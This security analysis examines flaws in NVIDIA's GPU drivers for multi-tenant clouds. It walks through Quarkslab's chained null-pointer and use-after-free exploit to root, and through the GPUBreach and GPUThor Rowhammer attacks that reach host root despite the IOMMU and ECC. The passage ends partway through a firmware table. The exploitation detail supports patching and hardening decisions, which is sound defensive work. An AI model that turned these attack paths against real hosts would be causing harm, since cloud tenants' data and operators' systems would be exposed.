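The totals for 2023 and 2024 each include one flaw that NVIDIA had already listed in 2022. Commercial databases can be much less complete than NVIDIA's own lists. For 2022, stack.watch shows 43 flaws across all NVIDIA products, fewer than NVIDIA listed for the driver alone.

A flaw enters the table when somebody finds and reports it, often years after a programmer wrote it, so the fall in the count by half between 2022 and 2024 doesn't mean the driver became twice as safe. The table also shows no simple effect from NVIDIA's publication of its kernel source in May 2022. The largest bulletin up to that time followed in November, but the next two years were quieter.

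A cloud operator has to exclude the flaws that don't apply to its systems. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA security bulletin for January 2026 reveals new GPU driver security issues* (2026) reports that only one of that month's flaws affected desktop Linux. One of the five flaws in Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), CVE-2025-33237, was in NVIDIA's audio driver for Windows.

Other dangers have no CVE, so the count excludes them. In July 2025 NVIDIA published a notice about Rowhammer, a way to cause errors in memory by accessing it repeatedly. NVIDIA rated the issue High but gave it no CVE number. Lin and colleagues later used Rowhammer to take over a host.

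Severity scores have a different problem, because they depend on assumptions about the attacker that may not be true in a cloud. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rated all 15 of the May 2026 flaws "Low" and noted that an attacker needed local access. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 and reported that most were High on NVIDIA's scale, with a use-after-free rated 8.8. The need for local access is a real obstacle at a company whose staff use their own workstations, but a GPU cloud sells that access to anyone with a credit card, so its operators should give the lower rating little weight.

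Scores from different years aren't directly comparable either. NVIDIA scored the old Windows flaws 8.8 partly because it marked them as having a "changed scope" (an attack can reach beyond the vulnerable component). Without that mark, a flaw with the same other ratings scores 7.8, as CVE-2025-33219 did in January 2026. The lower score may reflect a change in how NVIDIA assigns ratings.

Vulnerability counts and scores are poor evidence of whether an attack would work. radicalnotion.ai's *gpu driver* page lists 127 CVEs for NVIDIA's GPU driver from 2013 to 2021. Public exploit code exists for 20 of them, and none is in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Their absence is some evidence that attackers rarely used these flaws in that period, but the catalogue can include only attacks that somebody detected and reported, and an intruder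 with kernel privilege is well placed to avoid detection.

### Did AI cause the jump in 2026?

By 2026 AI systems had become good at searching code for flaws, so they are an obvious explanation for a bulletin that lists 114 flaws. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

The rise extended well beyond the driver. stack.watch recorded 34 flaws across all of NVIDIA's products in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 up to mid-November. Many of the latest are in software for building and running AI models, such as the training framework Megatron-LM. Other companies' products were affected too. Security NEXT's headlines from around the same time report 108 security fixes in one release of the Chrome browser and 76 in one release of Firefox. Better tools or more people looking for flaws could produce a rise across so many products. NVIDIA also had more products to search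 and more reason to expect attacks.

NVIDIA's list of acknowledgements offers a more direct test because it shows who reported the flaws. As of 30 August 2026, nearly all the credits went to named people and teams. Yegor Vasilenko, for instance, found the worst of the May 2026 flaws, and Sam Lovejoy and Valentina Palmiotti found CVE-2025-33219. One credit, for CVE-2025-33250, includes an "Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine" called Atuin alongside researchers at Tencent, and NVIDIA separately thanks an AI agent from Wiz without linking it to a CVE. But the list doesn't record methods, so a person named there may have used an AI model for most of the work or for none of it. It also predates the September bulletin, so it doesn't show who found those 114 flaws.

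The bulletins of January and May 2026 held only about 20 flaws between them, so most of the year's rise came in one batch. If many outsiders had begun to find more flaws with AI, the reports would probably have arrived more gradually. A single large batch looks more like the result of a systematic search, perhaps by NVIDIA itself, with or without AI. NVIDIA's security researchers had produced such batches before. They found all 20 flaws in a December 2022 bulletin on the company's DGX A100 computers.

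A change in reporting could also have contributed. On 1 October 2026, the day after the large bulletin, NVIDIA began publishing its bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats. A company preparing for such a change might also start giving separate CVE numbers to flaws it used to group together or fix quietly, but NVIDIA has not said that it did this.

AI probably helped to find some of the 2026 flaws, but only NVIDIA and the people who reported them could say how many. The practical consequence for a cloud operator is the same however the flaws were found. The September bulletin showed that the driver had contained scores of serious flaws all along, and attackers have access to AI tools too.

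### AMD and phone GPUs

The CVE counts for NVIDIA's and AMD's drivers measure different things, so they don't show which driver has the better record. NVIDIA assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. Since 2024, the Linux kernel's maintainers have assigned them for the kernel, which contains AMD's driver. They give one to almost any fix that might affect security, including many for flaws that nobody has shown to be exploitable. A higher count for AMD could therefore reflect this broader rule rather than a less secure driver.

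Phones are a more useful comparison because attackers have exploited flaws in their GPU drivers. In 2023 Arm reported signs of targeted attacks through a use-after-free in its Mali GPU driver, and in 2025 Qualcomm reported the same for three flaws in its Adreno graphics software. Almost any phone app can call the GPU driver without special permission, so the driver is one of the few pieces of kernel code that an attacker can reach from inside an app's sandbox, much as nvidia.ko is for a tenant in a GPU container.

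The hardware can also be at fault. In *Tile-Based Deferred Rooting*, Google researchers Jin and Bogaard demonstrated an attack on an Imagination GPU in an Android phone. When this GPU runs short of memory for intermediate results, it can request more, and it tracks that memory with a special register. A program could corrupt the register and make the GPU write its results to an address the attacker chose. The researchers used this to alter kernel code from an unprivileged app. Linux's built-in defences against kernel exploits did not stop them because the GPU did the writing. The hardware should not have accepted an address that an ordinary program could influence.

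These attacks don't transfer directly to NVIDIA's data-centre cards, which have different hardware and a different driver, but the skills behind them transfer more easily. Jin, for example, also reported CVE-2025-23244, one of the flaws in NVIDIA's April 2025 driver bulletin. Phone GPU drivers attracted skilled attackers because a graphics flaw gave access to the owner's private messages, and a shared AI server is a more valuable target than a phone.

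## How does a driver flaw become control of the host?

NVIDIA's bulletins describe each flaw in a sentence or two, too briefly to show how an attacker could use it to take control of the machine. Quarkslab published the whole path for two of the flaws that NVIDIA fixed in October 2025, neither of which would have been enough alone (Bastide, 2025). The attack starts with a program that has no special rights and ends with the same program running as root, the Linux administrator account.

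### A crash that the kernel survives

The first flaw, CVE-2025-23300, is in the step that maps memory from nvidia.ko into the unified address space. The driver treated every block of memory as if it belonged to a GPU. For a block that belongs to none, the driver's pointer to the GPU is null, meaning it points to nothing. A program could request that nvidia-uvm.ko map such a block, and the driver then followed the null pointer without checking it.

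Linux keeps nothing at that address, so the access fails and the kernel records an "oops", its term for an error in its own code. Linux can keep running after an oops, and Quarkslab's test system did so after killing the thread that caused the error (a thread is one sequence of instructions within a program, and it continues inside the kernel during a system call). This policy is useful because a server can survive a minor bug without restarting, but it assumes that the damage ends with the thread, as it often does.

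On its own, the first flaw therefore causes no more than the denial of service that NVIDIA expected.

### A record that outlived its thread

The second flaw, CVE-2025-23280, is in how the driver tracks operations in progress. For certain operations, nvidia.ko keeps a record in a global structure that all threads share. One function adds the record when the operation starts, and another removes it when the operation ends.

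The driver stored each record on the thread's kernel stack, a small area of memory for data that the thread's functions need only while they run. Storing data there is risky if other threads can find it through a global structure, because the driver must then remove the data from that structure before the stack is freed.

NVIDIA's programmers always used the two functions as a pair, so a reviewer who checked for a missing removal would have found nothing wrong. But the null-pointer crash happened between the two calls. The kernel killed the thread and released its stack before the second function could remove the record, so the global structure still pointed to memory that the kernel could now reuse. The next time a program opened a GPU's device file, the driver searched the structure and followed the stale pointer, which is a use-after-free.

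### From a stale record to kernel memory

A stale pointer may only cause another crash, but it becomes dangerous when the kernel reuses the released memory for something an attacker can write to. Quarkslab arranged for a buffer shared by the program and the kernel to replace the dead thread's stack in memory. The driver then treated the program's data as one of its own records.

The records form a search tree, in which each record holds the addresses of its neighbours. When the driver adds or removes a record, it may rearrange the others to keep the tree balanced. It does this by following the addresses in one record and writing new addresses at the locations they point to. The driver doesn't check these addresses, on the assumption that only the driver can have written them.

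That assumption failed in two ways. When the driver attached a new record to the stale one, it wrote the new record's address into memory that the program could read, which revealed a kernel address. The program could also put a false address in the stale record, and the driver would write to that address when it rearranged the records. The program chose where the driver wrote but had little control over the value, which was always a pointer to another record in the shared buffer.

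Even this limited write was enough, because Quarkslab used it to change a pointer to the kernel's description of an open file. That description includes the addresses of the functions that operate on the file. After the write, the kernel used a description that the program had forged, so it ran functions the program chose. By choosing ordinary kernel functions that copy data, the program could read and write kernel memory at will. It then changed the kernel's record of the program's identity to root.

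### Would it work on a GPU server?

Quarkslab's test machine was a ThinkPad laptop with an NVIDIA T550, a small workstation GPU. It ran Ubuntu 24.04 with the open modules from NVIDIA's 570 server driver, which is closer to a cloud's software. But the shared buffer came from Linux's video system, through the laptop's webcam. A GPU server has no reason to have a webcam, and some systems let only a particular group of users open video devices. A tenant in a container would need to use some other kind of memory. Quarkslab did not demonstrate one, although neither of NVIDIA's two flaws depends on a webcam.

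The method also needs a quiet machine. If another process starts or calls the NVIDIA driver at the wrong moment, the kernel may place its data where the attacker's buffer should go. Quarkslab expected the attack to fail most of the time on a system under constant heavy load, and cloud providers try to keep their GPU servers busy.

After a failed attempt, most new calls to the driver hang indefinitely because they wait for locks that the killed thread held. An attacker would probably get one attempt before somebody had to restart the machine, and the operator would have an oops in the kernel log and a hung driver to investigate. A successful attack leaves the driver in the same state, but that may not matter to someone who wants other tenants' data from host memory. Quarkslab thought an attacker with access to kernel memory could release the locks but did not test this.

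These obstacles explain why Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-23280* (2025) rates attack complexity as high, which, combined with the page's other ratings, gives a CVSS score of 7.0. The study proves that the two flaws together could give an ordinary program kernel privilege, but it does not establish whether a tenant could have done the same on a production server. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), attackers have since used flaws in NVIDIA's drivers to break into containers and a hypervisor at the South Korean company NHN Cloud. The company has not disclosed which flaws they used.

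The first flaw was a more immediate danger to clouds. Any container with normal GPU access could trigger it without a webcam or good timing, so a single tenant could have hung the driver for everyone on the host.

### The fix and the 113 days before it

NVIDIA fixed the first flaw by adding a check that skips steps requiring a GPU when the memory doesn't belong to one. It fixed the second by adding a function that stores the record on the heap, the kernel's general supply of memory, instead of on the stack, so the record remains after its thread ends. If a crash prevents the record's removal, the driver wastes a little memory, but the pointer in the global structure still points to a valid record.

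Quarkslab saw NVIDIA use the new function only where the crash had occurred. A crash elsewhere in the driver might therefore leave a stale pointer again, though Quarkslab had not tested this. During the disclosure, NVIDIA had pointed out that fixing the null pointer would make the use-after-free unreachable. That was true of the route Quarkslab had reported, but the use-after-free needs only a crash between the two bookkeeping functions, which the null pointer is one way to cause. NVIDIA fixed two other null-pointer flaws in the Linux driver in the same bulletin. Whether either could also have triggered the use-after-free depends on where in the driver the crash happened.

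| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | Quarkslab reports both flaws, and NVIDIA acknowledges the report |
| 14 July | NVIDIA tells Quarkslab that it can't reproduce them |
| 21–28 July | Quarkslab sends more details and a smaller demonstration |
| 8 August | NVIDIA promises fixes by mid-January 2026 and asks Quarkslab to wait until then |
| 12 August | Quarkslab refuses, keeps its deadline of 23 September and offers a conditional 30-day extension |
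| 18 August | Quarkslab agrees to wait until 23 October |
| 9 October | NVIDIA publishes the fixes, 113 days after the report |
| 14 October | Quarkslab publishes its study |

Quarkslab cited the 90 days that researchers normally allow a vendor and saw no reason to wait at least three months longer. In return for the extension, it asked which products the flaws affected and whether NVIDIA would release the fix separately from other driver changes. NVIDIA's original plan would have taken about seven months. The fixes arrived about three months ahead of that plan and two weeks before the agreed deadline, so the deadline probably sped them up.

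NVIDIA published the bulletin without telling Quarkslab first, and credited Quarkslab with finding only one of the flaws. Quarkslab had to ask whether the other fix was for the use-after-free it had found. NVIDIA confirmed that it was, apologised for the lack of notice and promised to correct the credit.

A fix from NVIDIA also has to reach the systems that use the driver. On 24 November 2025, more than six weeks after the bulletin, Ubuntu had fixed packages for the 535, 570 and 580 branches on its long-term releases. But it still listed both 570 packages and the 535 server package as vulnerable on Ubuntu 25.10, its newest release. It marked the 550 and 575 branches "ignored", so a cloud using either branch could not rely on a patched Ubuntu package and had to change branch.

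### A faulty permission check

A driver flaw can also give an attacker control of the host without corrupting the driver's own data. On 7 December 2026 NVIDIA published bulletin 5950, which covers a single flaw, CVE-2026-65152, in the Linux kernel driver. According to Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, the driver checked permissions incorrectly. A local user with access to the GPU's device files could alter memory that was shared with the host and supposed to be read-only. NVIDIA lists code execution and privilege escalation among the possible results.

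Quarkslab's exploit path required a crash, a dead thread and carefully placed memory. With this flaw, the driver may have run its code as written, but for a user who lacked permission to make the request. NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.8. For a flaw that requires an ordinary local user's privileges, that score implies low attack complexity and a changed scope, both of which are serious on a shared host.

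Schock does not specify which memory a user could alter, but shared program code is one example of memory that must stay read-only. To save space, Linux can keep a single copy of a program or library in memory for all the processes that use it. If one tenant can change that copy, the next process to run the code runs the tenant's version, possibly with more privileges than the tenant has.

Memory-safe code would not by itself have prevented this. A language such as Rust can guarantee that a pointer leads to memory that still exists, that an index stays within bounds and that two threads don't change the same data at once. But the programmer still has to express the rule for whether a particular tenant may write to a particular page. If the programmer tests the wrong permission, or tests the right one on only some of the routes to the page, the program is still memory-safe because every access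 goes to valid memory. A programmer can design types so that code holding a read-only reference cannot request a write. The compiler will then catch some omissions, but only if the rule has been stated correctly.

Rust would have done more against Quarkslab's two flaws, though it might not have prevented both. It makes programmers explicitly handle a value that may be absent, such as the GPU of a block that has none. The stale record is harder to prevent, because Rust normally cleans up a function's data when the function ends, and that clean-up doesn't run either if the kernel kills the thread halfway.

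Permission errors have long affected this driver, and not only on Windows. Vulners' *CVE 2016 7382* describes a missing check that also affected nvidia.ko and could expose arbitrary physical memory. Two of the May 2026 flaws are similar. stack.watch's *Privilege Escalation via Improper Permission in NVIDIA Display Driver (Linux)* (2026) describes a kernel-layer handler that did not preserve permissions properly, and MITRE's *CVE 2026 24190* records improper access to GPU resources on both Windows and Linux. Security NEXT also lists faulty access control among the causes of the September 2026 flaws. Memory errors are more common, however, so rewriting the driver in a memory-safe language would still remove a large share of its flaws.

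NVIDIA credits Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing, with discovering CVE-2026-65152. The fixes are in driver versions 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04, with a separate version, 620.70.10, for Tesla data-centre cards on the newest branch. Schock notes that an update takes effect only after the administrator reloads the kernel module or restarts the machine. On a shared host, either step interrupts every tenant's GPU work, which gives the operator a reason to delay.

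### What the kernel's own defences change

Linux has several defences that make flaws in kernel code, including NVIDIA's modules, harder to exploit. Quarkslab's program had to get past three of them.

Address randomisation loads the kernel at a different position each time the machine starts, so an attacker doesn't know where its functions are. The test system had only 512 possible positions (9 bits of randomness), which can still be a good defence if a wrong guess crashes the machine. But once the program had forged a file description, it could test each guess with a system call that compared two addresses and returned a routine error if they differed. It could therefore keep guessing until it found the right position.

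Stack randomisation shifts the contents of a thread's kernel stack by a random amount at the start of each system call. Quarkslab's program therefore had to search its buffer for the stale record, and it had to calculate the target of its write during a single system call, because the next call would have a different shift. The defence failed because it moves everything on the stack together. The distance between two values stays the same for a given build of the kernel and driver, so the leaked address of one was enough to locate the other.

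The third defence shuffles the order of fields inside important data structures when the kernel is compiled. Ubuntu distributes the same compiled kernel to all its users and publishes debugging files that reveal the order, so Quarkslab looked it up. A cloud that compiles its own kernel and keeps the result private would hide the field order and the exact stack distances from an attacker. This would make the attack take more work but would not fix the flaws.

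Halting on a kernel error would have been more effective. Linux has a setting that stops the whole machine after an oops instead of killing one thread. It would have ended Quarkslab's attack at the null-pointer crash, before the driver could follow the stale pointer. The drawback is that a tenant could use any flaw that crashes one thread to shut down the host. This matters less on a GPU server, because most new calls to the driver hung anyway after the crash in Quarkslab's test, so GPU customers would soon have needed a restart. A halt would still stop jobs that might have finished and any work on the host that doesn't use the GPU. For a host that holds several customers' private data, that is usually better than letting an attacker continue.

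The setting helps only when an attack triggers an error that the kernel detects. Many use-after-frees cause no crash until an attacker makes a mistake, and a successful attack may never cause one. A faulty permission check produces no such error, and randomisation helps little when the driver itself provides access to the memory. An attack that starts on the GPU can bypass the processor's protections by writing to host memory through DMA. For CVE-2026-65152, the reliable defence on a shared host is the corrected driver.

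## Does the IOMMU protect the host from a compromised GPU?

The IOMMU protects most of the host's memory from a compromised GPU, meaning one that an attacker can direct to read and write addresses they choose. It can't protect the buffers that the driver shares with the GPU, and in 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto took control of a host through one of those buffers. Their attack, GPUBreach, began with an ordinary CUDA program and worked with the IOMMU switched on.

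### What the IOMMU checks

A GPU reads or writes host memory by sending an address. With the IOMMU off, that address can be anywhere in the host's memory, including the kernel's. When the IOMMU is on, it looks up the address in tables that the host's kernel maintains and rejects the request unless a driver has opened that page to the GPU.

Operators can't assume that a server's IOMMU is on. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) notes that it is off in default BIOS settings (the BIOS is the firmware that starts the machine). *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) says this default is common on Ubuntu.

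The pages that NVIDIA's driver opens to the GPU include the status queue, where the GSP puts its replies, and a fault buffer, where the card's memory management unit reports failed memory accesses. The GPU has to write to both, so the IOMMU must allow it. A kernel module then reads what the GPU wrote and acts on it with kernel privilege.

The IOMMU doesn't examine the data, so it passes false messages as well as genuine ones. It also identifies only which device sent a request, not which part of the device. Only the GSP and the memory management unit are supposed to write to these buffers, but the IOMMU can't distinguish their writes from those of a tenant's GPU program, because they all come from the same card. Only the GPU's own page tables keep the tenant's program away from the buffers, so an attacker who alters the page tables can use the program to reach them.

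With passthrough, the operator sets the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only the memory of one virtual machine, which contains the driver's shared buffers. A false message could therefore compromise only the guest's kernel. On a server that runs several tenants' containers, the buffers belong to the host's kernel, so GPUBreach is mainly a threat to these servers.

### Rowhammer and error correction

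Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware regularly refreshes every row, once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory on many graphics cards. Each access to a row also slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit changes. The program never accesses the row that changes, so permission checks on that row don't prevent the attack.

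Memory chips have a built-in defence called target row refresh, which looks for rows that are accessed unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers overwhelm it by accessing decoy rows.

The other common defence is error-correcting memory, or ECC, which stores extra bits calculated from the data. NVIDIA doesn't disclose its method, but tests on an RTX A6000 suggest that it adds one byte of ECC to every 16 bytes of data. That is enough to correct one flipped bit and to detect two, but three can go undetected. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory on these cards and can slow programs by up to 10%, which is why some owners leave it off.

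Researchers described Rowhammer in ordinary memory in 2014. The Toronto group first showed it on an NVIDIA GPU in 2025 with an attack called GPUHammer, which flipped about two bits in each 128-megabyte bank of an A6000's memory. GPUHammer could damage the weights of another user's model, but it could not precisely target what it corrupted. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on ECC. The advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

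### GPUBreach: control of the GPU

For GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues again used an A6000 with ECC off. This was realistic, because they found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The host ran Ubuntu 22.04 and version 580.95.05 of NVIDIA's driver, with the IOMMU on. The attacker could run CUDA programs but had no other privileges.

GPUHammer had corrupted data, whereas GPUBreach corrupted the page tables that determine which data a program can reach. Changing one bit in an entry's page number makes the entry point to a different page. The attacker aimed to make an entry in the program's own page table point to another part of that table. The program could then rewrite its own translations and read or write all of the GPU's memory.

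The hard part was getting a page table into a row with a weak cell. NVIDIA's driver first puts page tables in an area far from programs' data, where an attacker can't hammer the rows next to them. When that area fills up, the driver takes more space from the pool it uses for programs' data. The researchers found a way to fill the area without using up the card's memory, and they could tell when the driver started a new area from a short delay in memory accesses. A fixed, separate area for page tables would have blocked this method.

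The researchers hammered six banks and found 34 bit flips, nine of them in useful positions. Finding each useful flip took about three hours. After that preparation, an attack took 17 seconds on average. Its key step worked in 44% of attempts, and the program repeated the step until it succeeded.

### GPUBreach: from the GPU to the host

The program could change the location field in a page-table entry to point the GPU at host memory instead of the card's own memory. The IOMMU worked as intended and limited the GPU to the driver's shared buffers. The attack reached beyond those buffers because the driver accepted the data in them.

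A long message from the GSP takes up several entries in the status queue, and the first entry contains the entry count. The driver copies the message into a kernel buffer that holds 16 entries, but it did not check that the count was 16 or less. The researchers replaced a genuine message with a false one with a count above 16, so the driver copied past the end of the buffer and overwrote a neighbouring record.

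The IOMMU would have stopped the GPU from writing to that record, but it had no control over the driver, which ran on the host's processor. The record contained addresses the driver would later write to and functions it would later call. By supplying a false address, the researchers could change four bytes anywhere in kernel memory, and they used this to change the program's identity in the kernel to root.

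The driver checked each message's checksum and sequence number. A checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who can write a message can also calculate its checksum, and the researchers could work out the next sequence number by reading the queue. A single comparison with 16 would have prevented the overflow.

That missing comparison was one of dozens of cases in which the driver trusted values from the GPU. In the fault buffer alone, the driver used more than a dozen fields without checking them. One identifies a group of processing units on the GPU, and the driver used it to calculate a position in an array. A value larger than the real number of groups would make the driver read or write outside the array. NVIDIA's programmers had written checks for some fields, but the compiler includes those checks only in debugging versions, so the driver that customers install didn't have them.

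The researchers demonstrated root access only through the message queue, so they have not shown how many of the other places an attacker could exploit. But a fix for the message length would leave the assumption in place elsewhere.

### How far the result extends

The full attack has worked on one GPU model. Lin and colleagues also tested the second half, from GPU to host, on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card. They observed no Rowhammer flips on either, so they simulated them. These tests are good evidence that the driver's flaws don't depend on the GPU model, but they are not evidence that an attacker could take over an L4. The researchers confirmed the flaws in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

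GPUBreach also assumes that the attacker already knows where the kernel is in memory, despite address randomisation. The paper cites published techniques for finding the address but does not include one in the attack. The assumption is reasonable, since Quarkslab's exploit got past the same defence, but it makes the demonstration slightly less complete than "root shell" suggests.

The attack works when several users' programs share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which runs them side by side. Nobody has tested it with MIG or confidential computing. It needs unified memory, so it can't work when NVIDIA's vGPU software disables that feature, as it does when several virtual machines take turns on one GPU.

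None of these limits makes the unchecked values safe. The attack used Rowhammer to gain control of the GPU's writes, but an attacker who gained that control by other means, such as altered firmware, could exploit the same mistakes in the driver.

The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them $600. NVIDIA replied that it might update its July 2025 Rowhammer notice, which recommended ECC. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* pointed out that consumer cards without ECC would remain unprotected. NVIDIA's reply addressed the bit flips, which are a hardware problem, but not the unchecked message length, a software flaw that a driver update can correct.

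Two other teams published GPU-to-host attacks in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both attacks require the IOMMU to be off, as Schneier notes. With it off, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write directly to kernel memory without exploiting a driver flaw. For an operator, this is the best argument for enabling the IOMMU, because it stops two of the three attacks, and the third needs a bug in NVIDIA's code to succeed.

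### Does ECC solve the problem?

All the attacks up to that point failed with ECC on, so NVIDIA's advice was sound at the time. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes the July 2025 notice as saying that researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". That overstated the evidence, because the early attacks flipped so few bits that two or three almost never fell within the same 16 bytes. Researchers had already defeated ECC in ordinary computer memory by causing more flips, and the GPUBreach paper warned that the same could happen on GPUs.

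In August 2026, some of the same Toronto researchers introduced GPUThor, an attack that accesses the rows beside the target much more often than the decoys, whereas earlier GPU attacks accessed both about equally. This required them to bypass an optimisation that merges repeated memory requests. They also found that target row refresh on these cards acts about once in every 72 refresh intervals, far less often than they had previously assumed.

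| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The researchers' main figure, an increase in flips of up to 23,500 times, compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor caused about 7,200 times as many flips as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as GDDRHammer. Even these smaller increases made multiple flips in the same 16 bytes a practical problem. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards.

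With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 still produced two kinds of error that ECC failed to correct. In 94 cases ECC detected an error but could not correct it. In one case three bits flipped together, and the pattern matched that of a different, single-bit error. The hardware therefore flipped a fourth bit, counted the error as corrected and let the program continue with corrupted data.

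The silent error changed a page-table entry without stopping the program. This let the researchers exploit the driver as GPUBreach does and gain root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

The GPU kills every running program after a detected error, which should protect the host, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted page table until then. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places suitable for the attack. With the IOMMU off, the program needed less than a millisecond to make itself root by overwriting its own identity in kernel memory, and it stayed root after the GPU had stopped. With the IOMMU on, the attack had to take a longer route through the driver, which was hard to fit into 10 milliseconds, and the researchers did not demonstrate it.

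| RTX A6000 | IOMMU off | IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|
| ECC off | Root by writing directly to kernel memory (GDDRHammer, GeForge) | Root through the driver's unchecked values (GPUBreach) |
| ECC on | Root within 10 milliseconds of a detected error (GPUThor) | Root through one silent error (GPUThor) |

The bottom right cell therefore depends on a single triple flip. The four banks make up about 1% of the card's memory, so the rest probably contains more places where triple flips could occur, but one observation is too little to estimate how many. The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000 they owned, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards gave them no way to turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports that the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC on.

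ECC still makes the attack much harder. With ECC off, GPUThor took 1.1 minutes on the A6000, including the search for a useful bit flip. With ECC on, the search alone took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. A tenant who rents a card for a week has enough time for this, but the operator could notice the rise in corrected errors during the search.

Attackers who only want to cause disruption have an easier task. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped everyone's work on the card until it was reset. Lin and colleagues estimated that this would keep a cloud server out of service for about five and a half hours a day. After each such error, the card replaces the damaged row with one of the eight spares in its bank. The ninth error in one bank came in less than 18 hours, and the card then reported itself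 as defective and became eligible for replacement. A malicious tenant might therefore force a cloud to take a card out of service.

NVIDIA learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and published a new notice in August. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, passed the guidance on to its members and told them not to treat ECC alone as a complete defence. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. "Block" is accurate for attacks that write directly to kernel memory but too strong for the silent error, which led to root with the IOMMU on.

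OSG adds that a driver update alone does not fully solve this hardware problem, and no update will stop the bit flips. But with the IOMMU on, both GPUBreach and GPUThor reached the host because the driver failed to check a length. A corrected driver would have blocked that route even if the attacker controlled all of the GPU's memory.

### Data-centre GPUs

The cards that train and run the largest models, such as the A100 and H100, use a different kind of memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose chips are stacked beside the processor. No one has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer bit flips in the HBM of an NVIDIA GPU.

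The evidence that HBM resists the attack is thin. GPUThor tested one HBM card, an A30 with HBM2, and found no flips. It also found none on several other cards with GDDR memory, including the A10, L4 and L40, which clouds rent out. The tests covered one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards and used patterns developed for the A4000 to A6000. They could not show whether the memory was sound or had a different form of target row refresh that would need different patterns. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also reported no flips on HBM2e under the same patterns.

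The memory type doesn't seem immune in principle. The GPUThor paper cites a 2023 experimental study of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, and a 2025 NVIDIA notice suggested that several GPU generations might be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

According to the paper, a triple flip would get past the A100's ECC just as it would on the workstation cards, because the ECC is of the same strength. Nobody has shown that an attacker can cause a triple flip on an A100. This has caused some confusion in the press. The Next Web cites a report that privilege escalation "can still work" on the A100 and calls this an open question. The A100 and later server cards have one advantage, which is that they can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it instead of stopping everyone's work.

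The H100's HBM3 memory has additional error correction inside the chips, which hides many bit flips from an attacker searching for weak cells. This does not guarantee protection, because researchers have defeated the equivalent feature in DDR5, the current memory for ordinary processors.

Rowhammer is thus a plausible but undemonstrated threat to a cloud that rents out only A100s or H100s. The values that the driver doesn't check are a more certain problem, since the same driver runs on those servers.

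### Earlier attacks by malicious devices

GPUBreach was new in its use of a GPU, but the mistake in NVIDIA's driver was already known. Lin and colleagues cite Thunderclap, a study by Markettos and colleagues that showed seven years earlier, in 2019, that an IOMMU can't protect a driver from its own device. Markettos and colleagues built a malicious peripheral from a programmable chip and attached it to a computer. With the IOMMU on, the peripheral took control of the computer through DMA by exploiting flaws in how the operating system handled devices.

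DMARacer, a 2025 study by Johannesmeyer and colleagues, looked for a subtler version of the problem, in which a driver checks a value in shared memory and then reads it again to use it. If the device changes the value between the two reads, the driver acts on one it never checked. So even a driver that compares every length with the size of its buffer can be vulnerable, unless it first copies the message to memory that the device can't reach.

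Cloud operators paid these studies less attention than they might have, perhaps because a malicious device seemed to require physical access. Someone had to plug in Thunderclap's peripheral, and a locked data centre is a good defence against that. GPUBreach used a GPU that the operator had already installed, so the attacker only had to run a program on it.

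## Can a cloud tell whether GPU firmware has been altered?

An attacker who replaced a GPU's firmware could send the driver false messages, as GPUBreach did, but would not need to cause bit flips. On NVIDIA's H100 and B200, a cloud can detect such a replacement by requesting a signed report from the card, but only if the server and the GPU are set up for confidential computing. On older GPUs, the cloud has to rely on the card's own startup checks. Neither method finds mistakes in firmware that NVIDIA issued.

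### The firmware on the card

Besides the units that do the customer's calculations, a data-centre GPU contains several small control processors, each of which runs firmware. Some of this firmware is stored in flash memory on the card, which keeps it when the power is off. The driver loads the rest from the host at every start.

| Firmware | Location | Survives a reset? | Does the driver reload it at start? |
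|---|---|---|---|
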